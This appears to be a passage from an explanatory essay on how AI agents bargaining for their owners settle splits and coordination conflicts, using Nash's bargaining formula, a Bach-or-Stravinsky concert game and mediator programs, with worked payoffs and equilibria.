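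More capable models might predict each other better, but that alone would not determine a split, because the result would still depend on whose policy is fixed. Results for today's models may give some indication of where these future models would start. Future models trained on human writing will probably at least recognise an equal split as the obvious proposal.

### The designers' game

If an agent's prompt or training affects what it gets, its owner has a reason to choose them with bargaining in mind. The owners then play a game of their own before their agents meet. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and coauthors in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The agents' deals varied more than deals between people did.

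Suppose two agents always divide $10 by Nash's formula, and each owner can choose how much risk their agent tolerates. Let Ann's agent value x dollars at x<sup>a</sup> and Bob's agent value them at x<sup>b</sup>. The formula then gives Ann a / (a + b) of the pot. If both exponents are 0.5, each owner gets $5. If Ann raises hers to 1, she gets $6.67. Bob then has the same reason to raise his to 1, which would return each owner to $5. If the law or Bob's supplier doesn't let him go above 0.5, he stays at $3.33. The formula gives a single split for any two agents, but that split depends on the owners' choices and the limits on those choices.

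This contest wastes no money, because the agents always agree. In the concert game, tough agents can fail to agree. Suppose each owner can build either an agent that insists on the owner's favourite concert or a flexible one that gives way to an insistent opponent. Two flexible agents toss a fair coin to choose the concert. Each cell shows Ann's average payoff per round, then Bob's.

| | Bob's agent insists on Stravinsky | Bob's agent is flexible |
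|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Ann's agent is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each owner does better with an insistent agent if they think the chance that the other's agent insists is below one third. In one equilibrium, Ann's agent insists and Bob's gives way. In another, the roles are reversed. In a third, each owner chooses an insistent agent with probability one third. Both agents then insist in one pairing out of nine, and Ann averages 2.67 and Bob 1.33, instead of the 3 and 1.5 they would get from two flexible agents.

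Each agent may be behaving sensibly, since it does what its owner built it to do. Making it better at reasoning about the concerts would not help if its instructions still forbid it to give way. The clash comes from the owners' decisions, which they may have made months earlier and without knowing whom their agents would meet.

### What a mediator can settle

A mediator here is a program that each owner can let decide for their agent. If both owners use it, the mediator tosses a coin to pick a concert and sends both agents there. If only one does, it always chooses that owner's favourite.

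Each owner then has a reason to join if they expect the other to. If Ann stays out while Bob joins, the mediator goes to Stravinsky and she can get at most 2, instead of the 3 she would average by joining. If Bob stays out while Ann joins, he can get at most 1 instead of an average of 1.5. The mediator also makes the coin toss public, so neither side has to trust the other's claim that its choice was random.

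The coin can also be biased. If the mediator chooses Bach with probability p, Ann averages 2 + 2p and Bob averages 2 − p. Ann always gets at least the 2 she could get by staying out, and Bob always gets at least 1, so joining is an equilibrium for every p from 0 to 1. Ann prefers a mediator that always chooses Bach, and Bob prefers one that always chooses Stravinsky. If each signs up only with their own favourite mediator, they face the same conflict they would have had without one.

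A mediator also can't undo a commitment that someone made before the mediator existed. If Ann has already released an agent that will always choose Bach and can't hand over its decision to the mediator, Bob's best reply is to accept a payoff of 1.

A shared protocol could help more if companies adopt it before they know which side of a deal they will be on. If a company's agents are equally likely to be in Ann's position or Bob's, always choosing Bach earns the company 2.5 on average, a fair coin earns 2.25, and always choosing Stravinsky earns 2. Companies that care only about their average payoff would all prefer Bach, so they would have no reason to bargain over the protocol.

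For the ten-dollar pot, the same uncertainty removes the conflict over the split but doesn't determine which split to use. A company that is proposer half the time and responder half the time averages $5 whether the protocol gives the proposer $5 or $9. It could accept any split that everyone used, though a company that dislikes risk would prefer an equal one. But a company whose agents only make offers knows its role and has a reason to hold out for a protocol that favours proposers.
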